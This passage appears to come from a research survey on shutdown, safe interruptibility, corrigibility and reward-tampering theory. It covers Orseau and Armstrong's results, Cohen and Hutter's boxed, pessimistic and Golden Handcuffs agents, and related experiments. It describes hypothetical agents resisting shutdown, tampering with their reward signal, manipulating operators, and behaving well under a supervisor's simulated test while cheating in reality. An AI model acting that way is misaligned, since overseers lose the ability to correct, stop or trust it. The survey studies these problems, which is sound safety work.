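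### What counts as safe

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I gives the probability that an interruption should start after a given history, for example because someone has pressed a button or the robot is close to a cliff.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ is what the agent does instead of its usual behaviour, such as stepping back or standing still.
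- The numbers θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, limit how often an interruption takes effect at each step.

Combining the scheme with an ordinary policy π gives an interruptible policy:

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

If someone presses the button (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues with its original policy. Designers can apply this to any policy, but what the agent learns while being interrupted can cause problems.

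A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ rises to 1 and still allows

$$V^{\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi),\,\pi^{\mu}}_{\mu,t}-V^{\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi),\,\pi}_{\mu,t}\;\to\;0$$

Here μ is the true environment, and π^μ is the best policy for it when nobody interrupts. Each V is the reward from step t onwards. The first policy in the superscript produced the history up to that point, and the second acts from then on without interruptions. The formula compares the reward the agent would get if all interruptions ended at step t with the most that any agent could get from the same position. The strong version of the definition requires this gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

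An agent can fail this test because it is too good at collecting reward. Suppose each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. One action gives a reward of 1 but leads to a room where operators may force the agent to do something that earns nothing. Another gives 0.9 and never leads there. Without interruptions, the first course is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If an interruption takes effect at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive never enters the room. That agent isn't safely interruptible, because a safely interruptible agent would keep entering the room despite the lost reward.

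### One update under two learning rules

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of Q-values. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry part of the way towards a target. If r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and γ the discount factor, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

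Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best action available in the new state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the new state is worth 1 if the robot carries on and 0 if it has to stop. If someone then stops the robot, the update target is still 0.9 for Q-learning but 0 for Sarsa.

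| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, carrying on | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Sarsa | The one the robot takes, stopping | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's uninterrupted policy, here carrying on | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

If the old estimate was 0.9 and the algorithm moves halfway to the target, Q-learning keeps the estimate at 0.9 and Sarsa lowers it to 0.45. After enough interruptions, a Sarsa agent will prefer to go somewhere else. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, changes only the action used in the update.

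"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, with bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. The agent must also explore less and less over time, yet still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions.

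This last condition conflicts with having a reliable button. If someone always presses it in a certain state, and every press works from the start, the agent might never find out what else it could do there. It can try a particular action only if the interruption fails and it also happens to explore. Orseau and Armstrong let both probabilities shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. The product of the two probabilities shrinks like 1/n, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying the action forever.

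Another permitted schedule lets both probabilities shrink like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, a press would still fail about 7% of the time. The agent makes a new random draw at each step, so holding the button down for three steps would fail less than once in a thousand tries. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticises the method for depending on a slow enough schedule. It proposes moving an interrupted agent into a virtual world, where it would appear to go on working and collecting reward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) treats the slow rates as a worst case, needed only if an operator tries to interrupt at every step. Endless exploration has its own dangers, which later agents in the school reduce by deferring to a mentor.

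### An ideal agent that doesn't resist

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for worlds with no limit on the number of states, where some mistakes are permanent. AIXI was poorly suited to this because it doesn't always explore enough, so they used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had designed in 2011 for all deterministic computable environments. This agent picks the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally it acts at random for a while, which helps it discover if its current model is false.

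In the original design, a burst of random actions starts at step t with probability 1/t. With so little exploration, a press of the button would have to fail with probability 1/log(log t), which is about 38% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent, with a probability that shrinks like 1/√t, which lowers the required failure rate at that point to about 7%.

In their proof, enough bursts escape interruption for the agent to rule out any false model that would keep lowering its reward. The bursts also take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so it nearly always follows the policy it has settled on. The average gap therefore falls to zero, and the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

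Orseau and Armstrong offer this as a counterexample to the worry, expressed by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The theorem shows that an agent with unlimited planning ability need not resist, but this agent plans as though every action it chooses will be carried out, and the theorem doesn't show that capable agents will usually plan this way.

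Other universal agents might behave differently. In 2026 Kim and Lee described AIQI, which has no model of its environment and predicts its future reward from what followed its own past actions. Interruptions would presumably lower those predictions, as they lower Sarsa's. Kim and Lee cite the 2016 paper as safety research but don't analyse how interruptions would affect AIQI.

### Indifference and corrigibility

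Armstrong had first tried to remove the motive for resistance by changing what an agent values. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that planned to turn on people would begin by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to make it value an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. Let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives. In every world where X happens, the AI's utility u becomes

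$$v=u-U(X)+U(\text{not }X)$$

where each U is the utility expected in that case, given everything that has happened so far. If the AI expects 10 without an explosion and 0 with one, the formula adds 10 to the worlds with an explosion. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before X then don't depend on how likely X is. He suggested using a quantum measurement for X, partly so that its probability would stay fixed. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might not keep the correction.

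Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) applied the idea to a shutdown button in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The agent should let them alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and build only successors that are corrigible too.

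In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for its normal task and another that rewards shutting down. If shutting down pays too little, the agent has a reason to block the button. If it pays too much, the agent has a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. To balance the two, Soares and colleagues add a correction after a press:

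$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}}\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shutdown}}\mid\text{press};a]$$

Here a is the agent's first action. With this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press it.

That certainty causes strange behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent calculates that this plan is worth 10. The agent also won't give up any reward, however small, to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

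| | Utility indifference | *Corrigibility* | Safe interruptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of agent | Maximises a utility function that people can edit | The same, with a shutdown button | Learns from reward |
| What designers change | The utility of worlds where a chosen event happens | The utility that follows a press | The agent's actions after a press and, for Sarsa, the learning rule |
| What the agent should do | Ignore the event's probability | Shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause a press, build successors that obey, and otherwise do its task | Learn the task as if nobody will interrupt again |

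Orseau and Armstrong describe the two earlier papers as first attempts at their problem. They kept the aim of an agent that acts as though no interruption is coming, but their proof relies on standard convergence theorems for Q-learning and on Lattimore and Hutter's work on asymptotically optimal agents, rather than on a correction to the utility function. The question came from Armstrong and MIRI, while the mathematics came from mainstream reinforcement learning and universal AI. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI calls the result a formal version of one piece of corrigibility and explains that the 2015 paper was about agents indifferent to changes in their goals, whereas the new one was about indifference to changes in their policies.

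### Agents that see the interruption coming

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but objected to press reports that it had solved the problem of switching off an AI. The method changes only what an agent learns after a real interruption. An AI that needed to keep running to reach its goal could foresee a shutdown before experiencing one. If it knew about the code that made it interruptible, it would have no reason to preserve that code.

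The Lattimore–Hutter agent is a partial reply, since it plans far ahead and still doesn't resist. But its plans never include an interruption, because Orseau and Armstrong put the interruption scheme inside the agent, and its models describe only the world outside. An embedded agent could model the scheme like any other mechanism and work out how much reward it would lose by being interrupted. Hudson (2025) makes the same criticism formally in *Corrigibility Transformation*, arguing that the 2016 policy needs a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal. This omission keeps the agent from resisting, though a similar one was dangerous in the anvil example.

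Acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it also handicaps an agent, because it has no reason to prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of interruptions scheduled for 2 a.m. every night, when people would want the agent to leave its work in good order. They thought this might need a completely different solution. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point to Jessica Taylor's "causal indifference", proposed in 2016, under which an agent doesn't try to influence its instructions but prepares for all of them. They add that causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed.

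Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, covers the person as well as the agent. Their example is a chatbot trained to prolong conversations, which might talk its user out of leaving or open a new window when the user closes the old one. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It leaves the person able and willing to ask whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping.
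- Shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

They prove that the person's expected utility is then never below zero, which they treat as neutral. This guarantee requires constant supervision. The definition also permits some manipulation, for example by an agent that cures cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power.

### Which algorithms respond to interruptions

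Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the best policy while following another one, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of the policy it follows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes an off-switch test, used this distinction to explain why the two respond differently to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the response depends instead on the equation that an algorithm solves in the long run. Safe Sarsa, for example, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. They also extended the Q-learning theorem from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that depend on its whole policy.

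Orseau and Armstrong hadn't known whether their approach would work for methods that search directly for a good policy. Langlois and Everitt studied evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those that earn the most reward. These methods take full account of interruptions, so they can favour a policy for avoiding interruptions.

In one experiment, a supervisor ran each agent's policy in a simulation before letting the agent do the real task. If the policy cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real attempt, with a penalty of 3 points. Cheating earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work earned 0 and 2.

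Q-learning and Safe Sarsa kept choosing the real task and trying to cheat, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring algorithms are arguably preferable, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward function is flawed.

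An agent shouldn't always ignore changes to its actions. In another of their tests, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves partly random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, and the ones that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

### Several agents at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the definition fails when agents learn from each other's interruptions. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty. Adam is then afraid to brake, even though his brake still works. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible for a single agent wouldn't solve this.

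The 2016 definition also depends on an optimal policy, and a car has no optimal policy until the other car's behaviour is fixed. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define "dynamic safe interruptibility" by how the agents learn. The agents must keep exploring, and their next update must not depend on the probability of interruption, given their current estimates, the state and the actions.

Q-learning can meet these conditions if every agent sees what all the others do. Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in a game with a single state. But if they can detect interruptions, they can discard the affected observations. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining data have the same transition probabilities as data without interruptions. Deleting whole episodes, by contrast, biased the single agent that came to prefer action a.

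### New definitions in 2025 and 2026

Hudson proposes a goal that an agent can pursue without resisting correction, even if it knows that it exists and that people may change it. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for that action if it refuses the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts the update.

Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to a button that blocks such requests. If it refuses all requests, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.8. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting, the best choice is to go straight and accept, for 0.91, so the robot has no reason to make the detour. The robot also has to care only about its immediate reward, since otherwise it would try to protect its future rewards. Hudson notes that if a way of blocking updates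 didn't reduce the robot's reward, it would remain as attractive as leaving them alone, so designers have to ensure that interference always reduces the reward.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result as a generalisation of the 2015 and 2016 papers. It considers worlds where an agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero, or tamper with its reward and receive a high constant value forever. If the agent maximises a single stream of reward, no reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 paper's requirements across such worlds. This is consistent with the Q-learning theorem, because an interrupted Q-learner doesn't maximise the reward it actually receives, and the theorem covers only one part of corrigibility.

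Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that neither prevent interruptions nor bring them about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since it may be good for an agent to encourage one when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

Some policy writers now put less trust in what the agent learns. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites Orseau and Armstrong's work among results suggesting that agents may act to defeat a stop mechanism. It concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and barriers that work without the agent's cooperation. The 2016 theorems only partly support this argument, because they also show that some algorithms do not learn to resist interruption.

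*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" much more broadly than the 2016 property. It says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that it can't tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard ways to stop both single actions and whole agents. It adds that stopping one agent may not be enough if it has delegated work to others, so overseers would have to track every process it has started. They would also need a safe way to restart the work if the interruption was a mistake.

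## Agents that avoid the unfamiliar and defer to a mentor

Outside controls help only while people can still use them. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen argues that an advanced agent planning to take over its reward would hide the plan until nobody could stop it. The agent might start a second program to keep securing the reward after people switch off the first. Cohen and his co-authors have therefore designed agents that would have no reason to plan this, either because the gains would come too late to count or because anything unfamiliar looks too risky.

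### Telling the task from the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. People send it a high reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. For a cleaning robot, one hypothesis is that clean floors produce reward. Another is that reward comes whenever a certain memory cell holds a high number, and clean floors have mattered only because a person looks at them and then sets the cell. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the cell.

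The robot could test them by changing the number while the floors are dirty. But its reward is whatever number the cell holds, so the result will support the idea that reward depends on the cell. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself the goal.

The test is also cheap for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose the robot has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.6 per cycle by cleaning, for a total of 600. The test takes one cycle and earns nothing. If reward depends on the cell, the robot can then collect 1 in each of the other 999 cycles. If not, it goes back to cleaning and ends with 599.4. When p is the probability it gives to the cell explanation, the test is worth

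$$599.4+399.6\,p$$

which is more than 600 once p exceeds about 0.15%.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's essay lists six assumptions behind the argument and discusses where each might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | What it adds | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It thinks of the cell explanation | A chess program that tries to win without modelling its reward |
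| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It sees that a test is worthwhile | Pessimistic agents and quantilizers |
| 3. It has no large bias against the cell explanation | It takes that explanation seriously | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. The test costs little under both explanations | It runs the test | Agents with short horizons, or that have stopped learning |
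| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some way of securing the signal exists | An agent in a sealed room |
| 6. It can beat a weaker player in any contest it is able to win | People can't stop it | An agent that isn't capable enough |

In a popular essay that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. The agent could always use more energy to make its reward a little more secure, and people need energy too. This last step is less rigorous than the rest, because an agent might interfere with its reward without harming anyone, and the six assumptions don't specify how much more secure further resources would make the reward.

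Cohen puts the chance of survival at no more than 61%. He attributes 48 percentage points to people stopping the dangerous designs by law or force, 10 to at least one assumption reliably failing, and 3 to nobody being careless. He calls these numbers deliberately optimistic. They are personal estimates and don't follow from the argument.

### Objections and replies

The most contested point is whether trained agents pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to shape behaviour, but the resulting agent may pursue something else. A chess program, for example, can earn plenty of reward by trying only to win. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of success, find out what causes the reward, and then do that. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy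 would find that it works elsewhere too.

Critics answer that an agent can understand where reward comes from and still not seek it, like a monk who knows that narcotics would feel wonderful but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen thinks the underlying motive doesn't matter if the agent still deliberately optimises reward. But an agent that wants to win a video game and one that wants the reward signal make the same moves until there is a chance to tamper with the signal, so success at video games doesn't show which kind of agent results from training. The 2022 argument is strongest for agents such as AIXI, which maximise reward by definition.

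In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence of how valuable something is, much as the signal from the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Manufactured reward would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that people discount once they know its source. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning similarly treated reward as evidence about a hidden utility function. However, people can discount an illusion because they can check the distance in other ways, such as by touching the object. An agent that learns its goal only from rewards has no independent check. Cohen believes people do have an independent check on reward, because evolution gave them many goals directly. Sexual attraction, for example, appears before any experience that could have rewarded it.

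On the third assumption, Cohen accepts that an agent confined to a small artificial world may never seriously consider the cell explanation. DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold is useful even though people chose its narrow problem for it. But he expects very advanced agents to be better than people at choosing such problems, so their operators would have little reason to keep them in artificial worlds. On the fourth assumption, anyone who objects that the test takes too many resources has to show that every version of it does, and he thinks that is hard to establish about an agent more inventive than its designers.

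He also rejects Everitt and colleagues' remedy for input tampering, because it would require designers to supply a perfect model of the world by hand.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

If the cleaning robot cared only about the next 10 cycles, the test would be worth a lost cycle only if the robot gave the cell explanation a probability of at least 1/6. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. Its boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward in it is 0.

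BoMAI maximises only the reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so any power it gained over the outside world would come too late to increase those rewards.

The agent learns partly by watching a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. The probability of such an episode is

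$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor, and η is a constant. When p is below 1, the expected gain from possibly calling the mentor is p × IG, or p²/η. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information in total. The sum of p² over all episodes is therefore finite, and the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to any chosen margin.

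The safety proof is harder because the memory-cell problem arises again. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding. It might also believe that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the data as well as the true one. Cohen and his co-authors drew a causal influence diagram in which the agent has no incentive to control the outside world, but they warn that such a diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model.

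Their solution is a new prior. Each model gets ℓ cells of memory for predicting rewards during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model needs fewer cells if it updates only the room during an episode and leaves the outside world until afterwards. If a tampering model needs 10 more cells than the true one, a β of 0.5 divides its relative weight by about 1,000, and a β of 0.1 divides it by 10 billion.

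Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room during the episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As modest support for the assumption, they note that successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments.

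This theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's early behaviour. The designers expect, but don't prove, that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its reward before it knows enough to plan anything elaborate outside. The design also limits the agent's usefulness. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct, so the operators would have to ask it to criticise its own proposals in later episodes. It might even threaten the operator with harm outside, though Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

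The 2025 training method *MONA* keeps a short horizon but doesn't need a sealed room. One of its test worlds contains boxes, a hole, and a camera that ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent is rewarded for every box, so an ordinary agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera first. A MONA agent has no reason to block the camera unless its overseer approves.

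### Planning for the worst plausible world

Short horizons don't suit long projects, and an agent with a long horizon has to explore. Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved in 2021 that an agent that eventually learns to act optimally in every environment must try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Ebtekar and Cohen write in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) that safety in fully general environments requires some outside guidance.

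In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent gets this guidance from a mentor, who could be a person or a trusted program. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

| Model of the world | Probability | Familiar plan | New plan |
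|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI would expect 0.81 from the new plan and choose it. A pessimist whose models must cover 95% of the probability includes model C, so it values the new plan at 0 and keeps to the familiar one. If its models had to cover only 85%, it would consider just A and B and choose the new plan.

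The agent also draws an estimate of the mentor's likely reward at random from its beliefs. If the estimate is higher than the agent's own pessimistic forecast, the agent lets the mentor act. The second assumption of the 2022 argument doesn't apply to such an agent, because it doesn't give full weight to the benefits of an experiment. It won't tamper with the memory cell as long as one plausible model predicts that doing so would lead to disaster.

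The main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as its designers choose, never cause an unprecedented event of a given kind. The theorem covers whole classes of events, defined by how much time and memory a program would need to recognise them, so designers don't have to list the events they fear. A further theorem shows that the agent's reward eventually reaches at least the mentor's level and its requests for help become rarer. But Cohen and Hutter don't show how long this takes, and more complex environments require more pessimism.

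### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Companies have used a related precaution when training language models. They reward good answers but penalize the model for straying from a base model that imitates human text. Cohen and Hutter wrote *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper shows how this precaution can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about what a person would do.

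The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an agent that is certain to take a particular action, it equals the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the base model gives that action. If a trusted person would do something harmful one time in a billion and the base model gives that action the same probability, the penalty is about 30 bits. In an unfamiliar situation, though, the base model has no data on what the person does, so it spreads its probability over many hypotheses and gives simple ones a large share. If a sixteenth of the weight is on hypotheses in which the person would take the harmful action, the penalty is only 4 bits. The four researchers prove more generally that, once something new has happened, the penalty for nearly optimal reward-seeking depends on how many bits it takes to describe the new event and the goal, not on how unlikely a person would be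 to act that way.

Their alternative replaces "wouldn't" with "mightn't". The base model gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the base model gives it 0, and the penalty for taking it is infinite. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. The agent therefore avoids anything the person would never do, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, but this also excludes useful actions that no person would have thought of.

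### When a hypothesis stops predicting

A pessimistic agent also needs a worst case. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that assign a value to a whole history of actions and observations. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that eventually stop producing output, so a utility function has to handle histories that end.

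If the break means death, designers have to decide how good each unfinished history was. But the break may mean only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. The agent's beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, each filling in the missing future differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this set with the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected utility over all the distributions.

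The choice can reverse what the agent does. In one of their examples, button 1 always gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives a reward of 2, but each press has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in the first cycle are weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later cycle.

| Meaning of a break | Always pressing button 1 | Always pressing button 2 |
|---|---|---|
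| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent that assumes the worst chooses the risky button because it considers only rewards of 1 and 2 possible, so even its worst case gives a reward of 1 per cycle. If 0 were a possible reward, the two readings would agree, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds generally when rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, an agent can prefer death. Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that AIXI can become suicidal if all its rewards are negative.

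Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one for which the distant future makes little difference. A discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, and 0 for never pressing it, then waiting one more step before pressing is always better. They don't propose a utility function that would make the agent safe, and they caution that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

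### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen make the agent pessimistic by changing the range of rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Rescaling real rewards into the top part of the range, between 1 − δ and 1, has the same effect, with L = 1/δ − 1. For example, squeezing them into the top 1% corresponds to an L of 99.

The agent is otherwise an ordinary maximiser of expected reward, but it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value, a per-cycle average that gives later cycles less weight, falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times to learn from the mentors.

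Suppose familiar work reliably pays 0.8. A new scheme would pay 1 in every cycle, but with probability p it would lead to −L forever. The scheme is worth

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-p(L+1)$$

so the agent rejects it once p exceeds 0.2/(L + 1). If every available plan carried the same risk, the agent would hand over once p reached 2/(L + 1).

| L | Rejects the scheme above | Hands over if every plan carries at least |
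|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary agent) | 20% | Never |
| 9 | 2% | 20% |
| 99 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 999 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The most the agent can gain from the scheme is 0.2 per cycle, while the possible loss grows with L.

The probability of disaster comes from the universal prior. For any event that a program can recognise, the prior includes worlds that behave normally until the event first happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Past experience can't rule these worlds out if the event has never happened. Their weight depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event. If the description takes 10 bits, including overheads, the weight is about 1/1,024, and L has to be at least 2,047 to trigger a handover. At 20 bits, L has to be about 2 million.

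In general, if K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E, and C is a constant, then

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

guarantees that the agent never triggers E before a mentor has. If a mentor triggers it repeatedly, the protection gradually wears off. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish harmful events from useful ones, so if a result requires skills that no mentor has, the agent may never achieve it.

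Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. In the first T steps, it falls noticeably short on at most roughly T^(2/3) steps. This improves on the 2020 design, which had one mentor and no such rate, and the new safety bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. The share of time that a mentor is in control falls to zero in the long run, but slowly. On the schedule used in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 26% after a billion.

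The guarantee also requires mentors who never cause the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. And the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What a real computer could keep

None of these agents can run as defined. BoMAI has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. No program can always determine whether the Golden Handcuffs agent's value has fallen below −1. For general utility functions, a program can sometimes approximate the best achievable value from below, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter say this doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate.

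The reasoning behind BoMAI applies to more agents than its theorem does. Any agent that maximises only the current episode's reward, and correctly believes that this reward will be settled before the door opens, has nothing to gain from power outside the room. The proof that BoMAI will come to believe this depends on its special prior and on a set of models that includes a true model of the world.

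The 2020 pessimistic agent comes closest to a computable guarantee. Cohen and Hutter showed how to adjust its prior to protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

The performance theorem in Golden Handcuffs holds for any weighted mixture of models that includes the true environment, even if the mixture is small and computable. The safety theorem requires the universal prior, because only that prior includes, for every simple event, a model in which the event leads to disaster. A smaller mixture would protect only against events its designers had thought of, and these agent designs were meant to make listing such events unnecessary.

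Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can fill the gap, since they may approximate Solomonoff's predictor. But a network could match that predictor closely on familiar data and still be overconfident in situations unlike its training data, where the safety theorem depends on the agent being uncertain.

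## What experiments have tested

Nobody can run AIXI to test the theorems about it directly, so experimenters train ordinary learning programs in situations like those the theorists described and check whether the programs act as a reward-maximiser would. A match shows that the problem can arise in a working system, though the system may not reason as AIXI does.

### Small worlds with a hidden score

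In 2017 Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg and four DeepMind colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer games in which an agent moves around a board of at most ten squares by ten. In most of the games the agent's reward is 50 points for reaching a goal, minus one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Each game also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In several games this score differs from the reward.

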